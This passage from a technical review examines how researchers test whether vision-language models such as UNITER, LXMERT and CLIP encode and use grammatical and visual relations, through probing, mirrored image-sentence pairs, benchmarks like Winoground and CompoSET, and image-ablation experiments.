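BERT computes its vectors from the sentence, and processing a sentence cannot add information about its grammar, so the vectors contain at most as much of this information (measured as mutual information) as the sentence does. If no two sentences produce exactly the same vectors, someone could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself.

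This equality is less certain to hold for images, because an object detector or the averaging of patches can discard detail. But unless the model discards the relevant detail, its hidden states contain the answer about the hat, even if the model is untrained, and a powerful enough probe with enough data would find it. Reporting that a model encodes a relation is therefore informative only if researchers also report what kind of probe recovers the relation and how well the same kind of probe does on a simpler input.

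Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most accurate probe available, since a weaker one underestimates the information in a representation, and comparing the result with a baseline. For English dependency labels, the uncertainty is 4.48 bits. It falls to 1.00 given word vectors that ignore context and to 0.45 given BERT's vectors. BERT's gain over the context-free vectors is 0.55 bits, or about 12% of the initial uncertainty, the largest gain in the eleven languages tested. For parts of speech, BERT beat the baseline in only five of the eleven languages. In several others its estimated gain was negative, which is impossible in theory and shows how much limited data affects the estimates.

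Pimentel and colleagues also object that selectivity penalises memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. But the two sides are closer than this suggests. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that selectivity and information gain have very similar errors if both use the same measure of loss. Pimentel and colleagues also accept that better representations may make information easier to extract, and they call for a proper definition of ease, for which description length is one candidate. Ease also matters for use, because a model's remaining layers can do only limited computation and probably can't extract information that requires an enormous probe.

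### Properties that the task did not require

Information that is easy to extract from a model may be irrelevant to the model's task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one set of models only on sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task, and a second set on the same number of ordinary examples. They then probed both sets for tense.

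In one type of model, the probe detected tense with 82.79% accuracy after past-tense training and 82.93% after ordinary training, compared with 50% for guessing. The results for the subject's number (singular or plural) were similar, at 78.81% and 79.53%. Much of this information came from the word vectors the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, but it remained above chance and almost the same for both sets of models.

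The separation by tense was imperfect, since the automatic labels matched the original ones only 89% of the time. A second experiment avoided this problem. Models had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the experimenters inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, yet probes detected it well above chance. Models with smaller hidden states did the task equally well but encoded less about the "c", so spare capacity may be one reason models keep irrelevant information.

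The starting word vectors matter especially for VLMs. VisualBERT and UNITER both start from BERT's weights, so any grammar that a probe finds in these models could be left over from training on text alone, whether or not it helps with images.

### Probes of vision-language models

Cao and colleagues also probed the hidden states of UNITER and LXMERT, layer by layer. They repeated the task of naming the type of a link (people, clothing and so on), but gave the probe the vectors for the phrase and the region instead of attention weights. For UNITER, accuracy was 93.51% at layer 1 and never exceeded 94.26% in later layers. These scores do not establish that the model connects words with regions, because the phrase "a man" is enough to answer "people". Cao and colleagues themselves warn that the text can leak the answer, which would also explain why the scores hardly change between layers. When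 the probe had to decide whether a phrase and a region belonged together, which requires both, its best score was the 59.12% reported earlier, not far above chance.

Another probe classified the relation between two image regions, such as "wearing" or "holding". Random guessing would be correct 3.33% of the time. Cao and colleagues compared UNITER's hidden states with the object detector's original features, and repeated the test with captions unrelated to the regions.

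| Input to the probe | Matching caption (%) | Unrelated caption (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Detector features | 36.38 | 36.38 |
| UNITER, layer 1 | 37.70 | 37.31 |
| UNITER, layer 5 | 47.67 | 37.49 |
| UNITER, layer 10 | 55.66 | 37.06 |

Nearly all of UNITER's improvement over the detector depends on the caption. Each caption in this dataset describes part of an image, so many probably name the relation outright. The result is good evidence that information moves from the text into the vectors for image regions, but much weaker evidence that UNITER works out from the picture who is wearing what. Testing whether it does would require captions that mention both things without stating how they are related.

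In *Finding Structural Knowledge in Multimodal-BERT*, Milewski, de Lhoneux and Moens (2022) tested whether multimodal models encode a tree over image regions. They parsed captions from Flickr30K and transferred each dependency tree to the regions its phrases describe, with the whole image at the top, to form a "scene tree". They then trained Hewitt and Manning's distance and depth probes on the region vectors of UNITER and of ViLBERT, which processes words and regions in partly separate streams. Their baselines were the detector's raw features and the region vectors just before the first transformer layer.

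Both models scored well below both baselines on distance, and their scores fell from layer to layer. They scored slightly above the baselines on depth, with no consistent pattern across layers. Milewski and colleagues conclude that the models do not encode scene trees, which fits the distance results better than the depth results.

Even a good model might not encode these trees, because two captions that describe the same photograph can produce different trees. In "A man in a hat", the hat depends on the man, so its region is placed below his in the scene tree. In "A man is wearing a hat", both nouns depend on the verb, which has no region, so the man and the hat are both placed directly below the whole image. A model that represented the scene regardless of the caption's wording would fail this test.

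The same probes recovered less grammar from the word vectors of UNITER and ViLBERT than from those of BERT on newspaper sentences, but about as much on image captions. Results for UNITER and ViLBERT were almost the same without the image, so the grammar in their word vectors does not seem to come from visual input.

*Seeing Syntax* (Dumpala, Arps and colleagues, 2024) examines a similar question, prompted by errors in image generation. Given the prompt "A cat chases a dog", Stable Diffusion 3.5 often fails to make the cat the chaser. Either the text encoder does not represent who chases whom, or it does and the part that draws the image does not use that information. The paper tests the first possibility by probing text encoders without any images. The probe combines word distances with a linear classifier that labels each word's relation. A word is scored as correct only if the probe finds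 both its label and the word it attaches to.

| Text encoder | Training | Layer 0 (%) | Layer 6 (%) | Layer 12 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Filling in missing words | 34.47 | 64.43 | 53.72 |
| FLAVA | Missing words, and matching images with text | 32.25 | 60.83 | 48.59 |
| CLIP | Matching images with text | 33.00 | 26.25 | 17.28 |
| MiniLM | Imitating BERT | 34.38 | 68.03 | 60.20 |
| Sentence-MiniLM | As MiniLM, then producing one vector per sentence | 34.02 | 57.59 | 22.79 |

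FLAVA, a VLM, scores almost as well as the text-only RoBERTa, so training on images does not in itself prevent a model from encoding grammar. Sentence-MiniLM is trained only on text, yet its last layer scores nearly as low as CLIP's. Sentence-MiniLM and CLIP are both trained to summarise a whole text in a single vector, which puts less pressure on them to encode how individual words connect. All the models that Dumpala and colleagues tested scored only slightly lower on grammatical but nonsensical sentences, so the probes were not relying mainly on which words usually occur together.

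The two parts of CLIP's combined score moved in opposite directions between layer 0 and layer 6. The share of words attached to the right word fell from 44.06% to 33.49%, while the share with the right label rose from 64.93% to 71.83%. At layer 6, the probe labelled 74.5% of subjects correctly but attached only 40.4% of them to the right word. When a caption has a single verb, such as "chases", a model needs only the labels "subject" for "cat" and "object" for "dog" to encode who chases whom.

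Dumpala and colleagues also report that larger CLIP models trained on more data did no better. This is true at the last layer, where the largest model scored 14.58%. But that model's score rose from 22.24% at layer 0 to 39.56% in the middle, so not every CLIP model shows the steady decline in the table.

These probes were all run on older models, none of which has the design that most current VLMs share. Wang and Xu's work on spatial information in ten VLMs is a better guide to newer systems.

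### What a low score can show

Ravichander and colleagues point out that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one. If a hidden state lacks some information, the rest of the model cannot get it from there. But a low score may mean that the information is present in a format the probe cannot detect.

Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, p and q. Let p be +1 if the man is on the left of the picture and −1 if he is on the right, and let q give the position of the hat in the same way. The man has the hat whenever p and q are equal. If all four combinations are equally common, neither number predicts the answer on its own, and a linear probe trained in the usual way will give "man" a probability of 0.5 every time. A small MLP can learn to compare the two numbers and be right every time. The model's next feed-forward layer can too, so the model could use the relation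 even though a linear probe cannot detect it. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) extends the distance probe to nonlinear patterns of this kind.

CLIP's low scores could have a similar cause. At layer 6, the probe scored 26.43% on its training sentences and 26.25% on new ones. Because it could not fit even the training sentences, more data would have helped little, but a more flexible probe might have done better. The same probe worked on RoBERTa and FLAVA, which rules out a general fault in the method. CLIP therefore does not encode dependency trees as simple distances between word vectors, but it may encode them in another way.

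Researchers can also probe the wrong position. In a model that processes text from left to right, the hidden state at "man" in "The man is wearing a hat" cannot contain information about the words that follow. A researcher who probes only that position will miss whatever the model encodes at "hat" or at the end of the caption.

Milewski and colleagues' negative result on distances passes some of these checks. They probed every layer and every region. The same probe did better on the detector's features, so the method can recover at least part of the scene tree. But their probe was linear, so the result does not rule out that UNITER and ViLBERT rearrange this information into a form that only a nonlinear probe, or the models' own later layers, could extract.

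## Tests with matched sentences and images

If a model's later layers extract a relation, its answers should reflect it. Nikolaus and colleagues tested answers because they think the work on VisualBERT's attention heads does not necessarily show how far a model is "actually using the encoded information when making predictions". Their test scores only the model's outputs.

### Mirrored items

Each item has a picture, a sentence that is true of it and a sentence that is false. The two sentences differ only in the predicate ("A man is wearing a hat" and "A man is wearing glasses") or only in the noun ("A girl is sitting" and "A man is sitting"). The noun and the predicate of the false sentence both appear in the picture, but they do not belong together. In the first example, a woman is wearing the glasses.

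Every item also has a mirror item, which uses the same two sentences with a different photograph. In that photograph, the man wears the glasses and somebody else has the hat, so the true sentence is now false and the false one true.

The photographs come from Open Images, a public collection with labels for objects and relationships. The labels are incomplete (a sitting woman may not be labelled as sitting), so Nikolaus and colleagues checked by hand that each false sentence really was false. The final set has 2,584 items, or 1,292 mirrored pairs. The sentences differ in the predicate in 1,486 items and in the noun in 1,098. A person who judged 500 items got them all right.

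Most of the models they tested have an output that judges whether a caption belongs to an image. Write s(I, S) for that score, I₁ and I₂ for the two pictures, and S₁ and S₂ for the sentences that are true of them. A model passes a pair only if

s(I₁, S₁) > s(I₁, S₂) and s(I₂, S₂) > s(I₂, S₁).

With the hat sentence as S₁ and the glasses sentence as S₂, there are four possible outcomes:

| Preferred for picture 1 (man in hat) | Preferred for picture 2 (man in glasses) | Result |
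|---|---|---|
| hat | glasses | pass |
| hat | hat | fail |
| glasses | glasses | fail |
| glasses | hat | fail |

A model that flips a coin for each picture lands in each row a quarter of the time, so chance is 25%.

A model that uses only the text scores zero, which is below chance. It ranks the sentences the same way whatever the picture shows, so its result is always in the second or third row. Suppose instead that a model usually prefers the hat sentence, but irrelevant details such as the lighting sometimes reverse its preference. If it prefers the hat sentence with probability p for each picture, it passes with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25 and is 0.20 for p = 0.72. Scores slightly below chance are therefore unsurprising for a model that has preferences between sentences but does not connect people with what they are wearing.

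### Cropping out the distractor

A model could also fail because it cannot recognise a hat. To check for this, Nikolaus and colleagues repeated the test with each picture cropped to the box around the person in the true sentence. The crop usually removes the woman and her glasses, so a model that only recognises single words can reject "A man is wearing glasses" because there are no glasses in the picture.

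The tests covered published models and versions that other researchers had retrained under equal conditions. The retrained versions all learned from Conceptual Captions, about three million captions collected automatically from web pages, with the same training tasks and image features. The table also includes Oscar, VinVL, ViLT and VL-BERT, which are VLMs from 2020 and 2021.

| Model | Published, full picture | Published, cropped | Retrained, full picture | Retrained, cropped |
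|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| UNITER | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| ViLBERT | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| CLIP | 0.20 | 0.59 | – | – |
| Oscar | 0.32 | 0.67 | – | – |
| ViLT | 0.40 | 0.75 | – | – |
| VinVL | 0.30 | 0.76 | – | – |
| VisualBERT | – | – | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| VL-BERT | – | – | 0.24 | 0.66 |

LXMERT passes 57% of pairs, so it gets between 57% and 78.5% of single items right, depending on how many of the failed pairs have one item right. It scores only slightly lower on full pictures than on cropped ones, so many of its errors are probably failures to recognise things. VinVL, by contrast, is the best model at recognising words in cropped pictures but is close to chance when it has to work out what belongs to whom.

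The gap between the two scores reflects more than this ability, though. Cropping also makes recognition easier by enlarging the person and removing clutter. But it could make recognition harder too, because the models have rarely seen such oddly framed pictures.

Rewording the sentences ("the man holds a camera" instead of "a man is holding a camera") changed the scores on full pictures by at most 0.06 and left LXMERT and UNITER clearly ahead. Nikolaus and colleagues attribute this lead to the models' training text, which consisted of descriptive captions or questions that people had written about the pictures, and to an additional training task that ties words to image content. For LXMERT that task was answering questions, and for UNITER it was aligning words with image regions. The quantity of data seems to matter less. LXMERT saw only about 180,000 different images, while CLIP learned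 from 400 million image-text pairs and scored below chance, as did nine other versions of CLIP with different training data or image encoders. But the published models differ in several ways, so the test cannot separate the effect of the captions from that of the training tasks.

### VisualBERT's heads and VisualBERT's answers

VisualBERT appears on both sides of the comparison between attention and behaviour, but as two different sets of trained weights.

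| | Study of heads | Behavioural test |
|---|---|---|
| Training | COCO, then Flickr30K captions | Conceptual Captions |
| Sentences at test | True captions written by people | One true and one false sentence from a template |
| What was scored | The best of 144 heads for each relation | The output of the whole model |
| Result | 44.64% for subjects (baseline 23.19%) | 0.20 (chance 0.25); 0.64 when cropped |

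Nikolaus and colleagues could not test the original model because it needs a caption known to be correct, which Open Images does not supply. The model learned to judge captions in pairs, using the correct caption to decide whether the other is also correct.

A retrained model's score is a poor guide to the original's, since the same retraining took UNITER from 0.54 to 0.24 and LXMERT from 0.57 to 0.20. This is a strong reason for caution about concluding that VisualBERT's heads link verbs to their subjects but the model then ignores the link. The original VisualBERT learned from COCO, whose captions are more descriptive, and might have scored higher than 0.20, though perhaps only slightly, since Oscar, whose training data also included COCO, scored 0.32.

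We also do not know whether the retrained VisualBERT has heads like those in the original. Scoring its heads on annotated captions would show this. If it does have such heads, a score of 0.20 would be good evidence that the links contribute little to this judgement. Otherwise, its attention and its answers would both be poor, so the results would not conflict.

Even a single model could have attention heads that link words to the right image regions and still give wrong answers. A head can link "wearing" to the man equally well in both sentences, so the model could make full use of that head and still fail to check what the man has on. The two results are therefore some evidence against the claim that VisualBERT uses syntactic grounding, but they do not refute it.

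UNITER shows the reverse pattern. It scores more than twice chance on the behavioural test, although a classifier given all its attention weights was near chance at judging whether a phrase refers to a region. The tasks differ, but matching "man" to the right region seems to be part of what the behavioural test requires. The information is presumably in a form that this classifier could not read, such as a ranking of regions within one picture or the content of the hidden states. The behavioural score cannot show which form it is, because many different internal mechanisms could produce the same score.

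### Earlier tests and the text-only shortcut

Tests with matched sentences or images existed before 2022. SVO-Probes (2021), by Lisa Anne Hendricks and Aida Nematzadeh, has 36,841 items in which a model must choose which of several similar pictures matches a sentence. According to Nikolaus and colleagues, it showed that models had more trouble with verbs than with subjects and objects, and that a model trained on COCO did better than the same model trained on the larger Conceptual Captions dataset.

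VALSE (2022) keeps the picture fixed and changes the sentence. In each of its 8,782 items, a model must choose between a correct caption and an altered one. The items cover a range of topics, including actions, counting, plurals and spatial relations. Winoground (2022) has only 400 items but is stricter. Each item has two pictures and two captions made of the same words in a different order, and the model must match each caption to its picture.

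When a test offers a choice of captions for a single picture, a VLM could do well by recognising bad sentences, because an altered caption often sounds odd. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, give an example from ARO, another test of this kind: "The boy is playing in the park" against "The park is playing in the boy". They gave the captions from several tests to LLaMA2-13B, a text-only language model, and counted the caption to which it gave the higher probability as its answer. On VALSE it averaged 65.4% without the pictures, while CLIP averaged 64.0% with them. On the items that swap the participants in an action, which come closest to testing who did what, the text-only model scored 85.1% and CLIP 68.6%.

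Nikolaus and colleagues' mirror items close this loophole because each sentence is true of one image and false of the other. The matching in Winoground also closes it.

### When the score hides what the model has

Winoground reports three scores. The text score requires the model to rate each picture as a better match for its own caption than for the other caption. The image score requires it to rate each caption as a better match for its own picture than for the other picture. The group score requires both.

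The chance level for the group score is one in six, as Delisle and Perona (2026) derive in *CompoSET*. A model passes only if the two correct combinations have the two highest of the four scores. Four random scores can fall in 4! = 24 orders, and 2 × 2 = 4 of these put the correct combinations on top, so chance is 4/24.

The image score can fail for a reason unrelated to the difference between the captions. Suppose a model gives these scores:

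| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Picture 2 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Each picture scores higher with its own caption than with the other caption. But picture 2 scores higher than picture 1 on both captions, perhaps because it shows the shared content more clearly, so caption 1 is matched to the wrong picture and the model fails. If we subtract each picture's average score, the rows become (0.01, −0.01) and (−0.005, 0.005), and every picture and caption is matched correctly.

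Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, made a similar correction to CLIP, which encodes the picture and the caption separately, each as one vector, and compares the two. They removed the part of each picture's vector that lies along the average of the two caption vectors. This raised one CLIP version's group score from 9% to 31% without retraining.

The correction cannot change which caption a picture prefers. If the caption vectors C₁ and C₂ both have length 1, then

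(C₁ + C₂) · (C₁ − C₂) = 1 − 1 = 0

so the average is at right angles to the difference between the captions, and removing one leaves the other alone. The corrected group score is therefore exactly the old text score, 31%. Nikolaus and colleagues score only the choice between sentences, as the text score does, so this correction would not rescue any of the models that failed their test.

A preference for one sentence can hide information in much the same way. The toy model from the start of the report does this when r has a small weight. The picture then moves P(hat) slightly in the right direction, but the model still answers "hat" both times and so fails the mirrored pair.

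Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, propose a criterion that would count this as a pass. They add up the scores for the correct combinations and check whether the total is higher than for the wrong ones:

s(I₁, S₁) + s(I₂, S₂) > s(I₁, S₂) + s(I₂, S₁)

Comparing the two complete pairings cancels any general preference for one picture or sentence. On Winoground, this raised the result for SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, from 10.25% to 67%. But chance also rises, from one in six to one in two, because there are only two ways to pair the images and sentences. The new result is 17 points above chance, so the scores contain some information about the correct pairing, but the result is much weaker than the rise from 10.25% to 67% suggests.

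In other cases the information does not reach the score. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, used artificial scenes of two objects, each with its own colour or texture. CLIP matched the image to a correct caption, such as "an orange square and a blue triangle", over the same caption with the colours swapped 56%, 51% and 50% of the time on three datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Yet linear probes on the image vectors identified the colour or texture of a given object with at least 95% accuracy, and probes on the caption vectors did better still.

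If a picture's vector encoded only which two colours were present, a probe could still name the right colour for an object half the time, so random guessing among eight colours (12%) is too low a baseline. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to recognise colours without connecting them to objects. A probe on those encoders' picture vectors reached 66%, against 96% for CLIP. This 30-point difference is better evidence that CLIP encodes which colour goes with which object.

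They then inserted a single matrix A into CLIP's comparison, which changed it from

image vector · caption vector

to

image vector · (A × caption vector)

They trained only A, using captions with swapped colours as wrong answers. Accuracy on new combinations rose to between 94% and 97%. As with a large probe, part of this gain comes from training A itself, which has about 590,000 parameters. But a matrix can only rearrange what is in the two vectors, so both must already contain the link between colour and object. The vectors store this link in directions that don't line up, so the ordinary comparison doesn't detect it. Failure on matched pairs is therefore weak evidence about what CLIP's encoders contain, at least for colours. These scenes cannot show whether the same holds for people and what they wear.

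### Short captions and unrecognised parts

Test sentences can also be unlike the captions the model was trained on. Nikolaus and colleagues point out that training captions often describe everything important in a picture, whereas "A man is wearing a hat" leaves out the woman beside him. A model might give the sentence a low score because it is incomplete. The cropped control does not rule this out, because the sentence describes the whole cropped picture. Both sentences in an item are about equally incomplete, though, so the effect should mostly cancel when the model compares them.

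CompoSET, a newer set of matched pairs, has short, medium and long captions for the same pictures, so it gives a rough check on whether short captions lower scores. Most of the CLIP-like models that Delisle and Perona tested lost two or three points on the group score when the captions became longer, so short captions were evidently not the problem for those models. The result may not apply to LXMERT or UNITER, which have a different design.

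A more serious possibility is that models fail to recognise the parts. In *Where Does Composition Break?*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) tested each object, attribute and relation on its own ("There is a sofa in the image" against "There is a chair in the image") and again in a full caption with the same word replaced. CLIP chose correctly in 69.5% of the comparisons when the part stood alone, where guessing gives 50%, and lost only about 2% of that accuracy with the full caption. Most of its errors on full captions would therefore have occurred with the part alone. The false captions replace a word with another that doesn't fit the picture, so a model can reject them without working out how the parts are linked. The test therefore doesn't measure linking, but it does show how easily a recognition problem can be mistaken for a linking problem.

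### Pictures that differ in one detail

Passing a mirrored pair shows that the picture affected the model's answer, since the two sentences were the same both times. This comes close to showing that the model uses the relation, but the two photographs also show different people in different places, and the model may respond to one of those differences.

Nikolaus and colleagues looked for such shortcuts. LXMERT's preferences did not correlate significantly with the size or position of the people in the picture, but they did correlate, at 0.30, with how confidently an object detector recognised what each sentence mentions. A model that always chooses whatever is easier to see would pass any pair in which the hat is clearer in one photograph and the glasses are clearer in the other. A correlation of 0.30 explains only about 9% of the variation, so this shortcut is unlikely to account for most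 of LXMERT's passes.

Delisle and Perona's CompoSET reduces the problem by editing a picture instead of finding a second one. It has 1,776 pairs built from 80 synthetic but natural-looking scenes. To make each pair, an image generator changed one detail and a person checked the result. On average, 8% of the pixels differ within a pair, compared with about 97% in Winoground.

All 22 CLIP-like models scored below chance on the group score, and the best reached 13.9%. The models scored between 17.2% and 52.4% when one object changed colour, but 21 of the 22 scored 5.8% or less when two objects exchanged colours. They can detect that something is red, but their scores barely depend on which object is red.

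A model that is indifferent to who has which colour should get a group score near zero. Suppose its score is just one number for the picture plus one for the caption. It then matches both captions to whichever picture has the higher number, so it never passes, just as a text-only model scores zero on the mirrored items. Delisle and Perona infer from these very low scores that the models systematically prefer the wrong assignment, but indifference is a simpler explanation.

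At least one chat model did better. On a subset of 200 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 42.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12.0% and 13.0%. These models chose between two options in a prompt, so their results are not directly comparable with those of the CLIP-like models. The order of the options also causes errors. Gemini chose the correct picture 76.5% of the time when it came first and 30.0% when it came second. Delisle and Perona asked every question in both orders and averaged the results, which balances the bias but does not remove these errors.

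Zhu and colleagues report a group score of 69.75% on Winoground for GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The previous best was 58.75%, and the estimate for human performance is 85.5%. They also report 91.38% for GPT-4.1 and describe it as the first result above human performance, but they used an easier criterion for that score than the one behind the human estimate. All these chat models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, so the scores are a lower limit on what current systems can do.

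### Picture, sentence and match tested separately

The tests so far give a single verdict on a model's handling of picture and sentence together. Abtahi and Maksud (2026), in *ROLECUE*, split the task into three questions. Their 192 generated images show a person in a red shirt and a person in a blue shirt, one of whom is doing something to the other, such as pushing or carrying. A model has to answer:

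- from the picture alone, who is doing the pushing;
- from a sentence alone, who is doing the pushing;
- from both, whether the sentence describes correctly who is doing it.

The sentences come in six languages and two orders. The person who acts (the agent) comes first in "Red pushes blue", and the person acted upon (the patient) comes first in "Blue is pushed by red". A model that takes the first person mentioned to be the agent gets the second sentence wrong. Abtahi and Maksud independently vary who acts in the picture, who acts in the sentence and which of them the sentence mentions first. They ask every question twice, reversing the answer options the second time.

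Eight models with public weights gave very uneven results. Qwen3-VL-32B was nearly perfect on the joint question, and InternVL3.5-38B scored at least 90% in every language with the patient first. Three models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family also had generally high scores, with some variation between languages. So the task is largely within reach of recent large models. Some of the others failed in revealing ways:

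| Model | Sentences | Picture alone (%) | Sentence alone (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | Japanese, patient first | 99.4 | 100.0 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Japanese, agent first | 99.0 | 100.0 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Turkish, patient first | 99.0 | 100.0 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | German, patient first | 99.4 | 36.4 | 18.8 |

In the first row, the model can tell who acts in the picture and who acts in the sentence, but its accuracy is close to chance when it has to compare them. Abtahi and Maksud also took the model's separate answers to the first two questions and counted a match whenever the two answers agreed. This method was 44.9 points more accurate than the model's own comparison.

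Much of this gap comes from a bias towards answering yes. InternVL3.5-8B accepted 99.4% of the sentences that matched the picture and 90.3% of those that did not. When Abtahi and Maksud adjusted the threshold for a yes, using actions other than the one under test to choose it, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 87.8%. The match between picture and sentence was therefore affecting the model's score, but rarely by enough to turn a yes into a no. The test of Nikolaus and colleagues avoids this particular bias, because a general tendency towards yes raises the scores of both sentences.

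Qwen2.5-VL-32B has a different problem with German. It scored 18.8% on the joint question, where a model that ignored who acts in the picture would get 50%, so its answers do depend on who acts, but in the wrong direction. It probably takes the first person in the sentence to be the agent and then compares this misreading correctly with the picture. This counts as use of the visual relation in the sense adopted here, even though the score is below chance. MiniCPM-V-4.5 scored even lower on the same sentences, at 6.8%, but its scoring counts an item as wrong if the two answers conflict, so inconsistency may explain part of the low score.

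A model can also succeed on the joint question without succeeding on the separate ones. Qwen3-VL-8B identified the agent in only 16.7% of the English patient-first sentences when given the sentences alone, but did much better when judging them against a picture. Telling the model to identify both agents before comparing them did not help, and on Japanese agent-first sentences it lowered accuracy from 62.5% to 54.2%. The instructions were in English for all six languages, which may have made the task harder for some models.

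Abtahi and Maksud do not treat the separate answers as a measurement of the model's internal states. InternVL3.5-8B gives the right agent when asked for it, but it may not compute the agent in the same way, or at all, when asked whether a sentence fits. Finding out would require examining its hidden states while it answers the joint question.

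## Removing or degrading the image

Researchers can also remove all or part of the image and repeat the question. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need the removed content to give it. The test requires no access to hidden states, so outsiders can run it on closed models.

However, a model can use the evidence and still give the same answer when that evidence is removed. In the toy model with a weight of 3 on the relation, P(hat) was 0.99 for the man in a hat and 0.17 for the man in glasses. A blank picture contains no information about who wears what, so r is 0 and P(hat) is 0.80. The answer is still "hat" because the text alone makes it more likely. Removing evidence can therefore miss a dependence that reversing it would reveal. Recording probabilities helps because they at least show the fall from 0.99 to 0.80.

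### Words without regions, and regions without words

Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021), in *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, measured probabilities in this way. They tested VisualBERT, UNITER, VL-BERT, LXMERT and ViLBERT, all retrained on Conceptual Captions, using photographs and captions from Flickr30K Entities. They hid a phrase in the caption, such as "girl", and had the model predict it with the whole image, without the regions that show the girl, and without any regions. To remove a region, they replaced its vector with the average over the dataset, which looks normal to the model but carries no information. The measure is the loss in bits:

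loss = −Σ log₂ P(w_i | other words, regions)

The sum runs over the hidden words w_i. If a model gives "girl" a probability of 1/4 with the image and 1/16 without it, the loss rises from 2 bits to 4.

Removing the whole image made predictions worse by up to 25%, with the smallest effect on VisualBERT and the largest on ViLBERT. The models did better than a text-only BERT trained further on the same captions (5.39 bits) when they had the image, and worse when they didn't. The rise in loss therefore overstates what the image adds, because loss would have risen less in a model that had learned to work without images.

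Removing only the girl's regions had a much smaller effect than removing everything, partly because neighbouring boxes also show some of her. When Frank and colleagues removed more of the overlapping boxes, the loss rose, and under the strictest settings, the object mattered more than the rest of the picture.

They then reversed the test by hiding a region of the image and having the model predict what it shows. They measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's probabilities for 1,601 object categories and those of the object detector. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Removing the matching phrase raised the divergence by only 0.5% to 3%, and removing the whole caption raised it by 1% to 10%. So the models hardly used the words, even though the caption often named the hidden object.

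Frank and colleagues suspect that the models disregard the text because their training labels were unreliable. The models learned to reproduce the detector's categories, but the detector's first choice agreed with the human label in only 38% of the 10,159 cases where the two could be compared. When the label is so often wrong, reading "girl" does not help much in predicting it. Changing the training loss, the starting weights or the masking of overlapping boxes made no real difference. Neither did scoring the models against human labels, which fits the idea that they had already learned to disregard the text. Retraining on clean labels would test this explanation directly.

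### Blurring what the question asks about

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, applied a local version of the test to six current VLMs with public weights. Given a question such as "Is there a spoon in the image?", a detector looks for the spoon, and a program blurs that region. Write x for the original picture, x_σ for the blurred one, q for the question and f for the model's probabilities for the next token. The Visual Sensitivity Index is

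VSI = KL(f(· | x, q) ‖ f(· | x_σ, q))

Zhang calls a sample insensitive if its VSI is below 0.05. Between 40% and 97% of samples were insensitive, depending on the model and the test.

The cut-off for insensitivity allows some change in the model's answer probabilities. If P(yes) falls from 0.90 to 0.80, the VSI is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.04, which still counts as insensitive. For Qwen3-VL-8B, 41.5% of 200 samples were below 0.05 when part of the picture was blurred, but only 24.5% were below 0.01. When Zhang blurred the whole picture, only 6% were below 0.05, so the model clearly depends on the picture, but often not on the part blurred in the partial test.

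Sometimes a model's answer should stay the same when the detected region is blurred. One of the tests, POPE, asks whether an object is in a photograph, and about half of its questions concern absent objects. The detector returned a box for more than 97% of POPE questions, so it must often have boxed something else. Blurring an unrelated region should not change a correct "no".

Zhang also trained linear probes on the output of each model's vision encoder, using 83 pictures on which Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive. The probes told blurred pictures from clean ones with 72% to 79% accuracy, while the models' top answer changed on only 2% to 11% of the same pictures. Zhang concludes that the encoder detects the blur but the language model does not pass it on.

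The probes, however, detect whether an image is blurred, not what the right answer is. A blurred spoon may still be recognisable as a spoon, and then "yes" remains correct. Zhang's measure of the gap, probe accuracy minus the rate of changed answers, is also misleading, because a probe that guessed at random would score 50% and still produce a gap of at least 39 points. The actual gaps are 66 to 71 points, so the probes do detect a real signal, but it is about sharpness. To show that the encoder holds evidence the model doesn't use in its answer, a probe would have to recover the right answer on pictures where that answer changes.

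### Four reasons why an answer can survive

Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, removed image tokens at random just before the language model received them. With 75% of the tokens gone, Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only about 3% of their accuracy on POPE, and two larger models showed no steady decline at all. There are at least four possible explanations, and different controls test them:

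| Explanation | Control | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The remaining tokens repeat what the lost ones carried | Cover the picture itself, before the encoder processes it | Accuracy falls much further |
| The question needs only coarse detail | Remove or replace just the object in question | The answer stays the same |
| The text makes the answer likely (a language prior) | Remove the whole picture, or give the question to a text-only model | Accuracy stays well above chance |
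| The model guesses among few options | Compare with chance, or ask open questions | Accuracy is at chance, or collapses on open questions |

Repetition between tokens explains much of why removing them does little harm. If an object covers eight tokens and each has a 75% chance of removal, at least one survives about 90% of the time (1 − 0.75⁸). A surviving token may also carry information that the encoder mixed in from its neighbours. When Lan and colleagues blacked out 75% of the picture, accuracy on POPE fell by 14 to 19 points across seven models, far more than when tokens were removed. The comparison is rough, because a black area can hide an object entirely, while random token removal spreads the loss across all objects.

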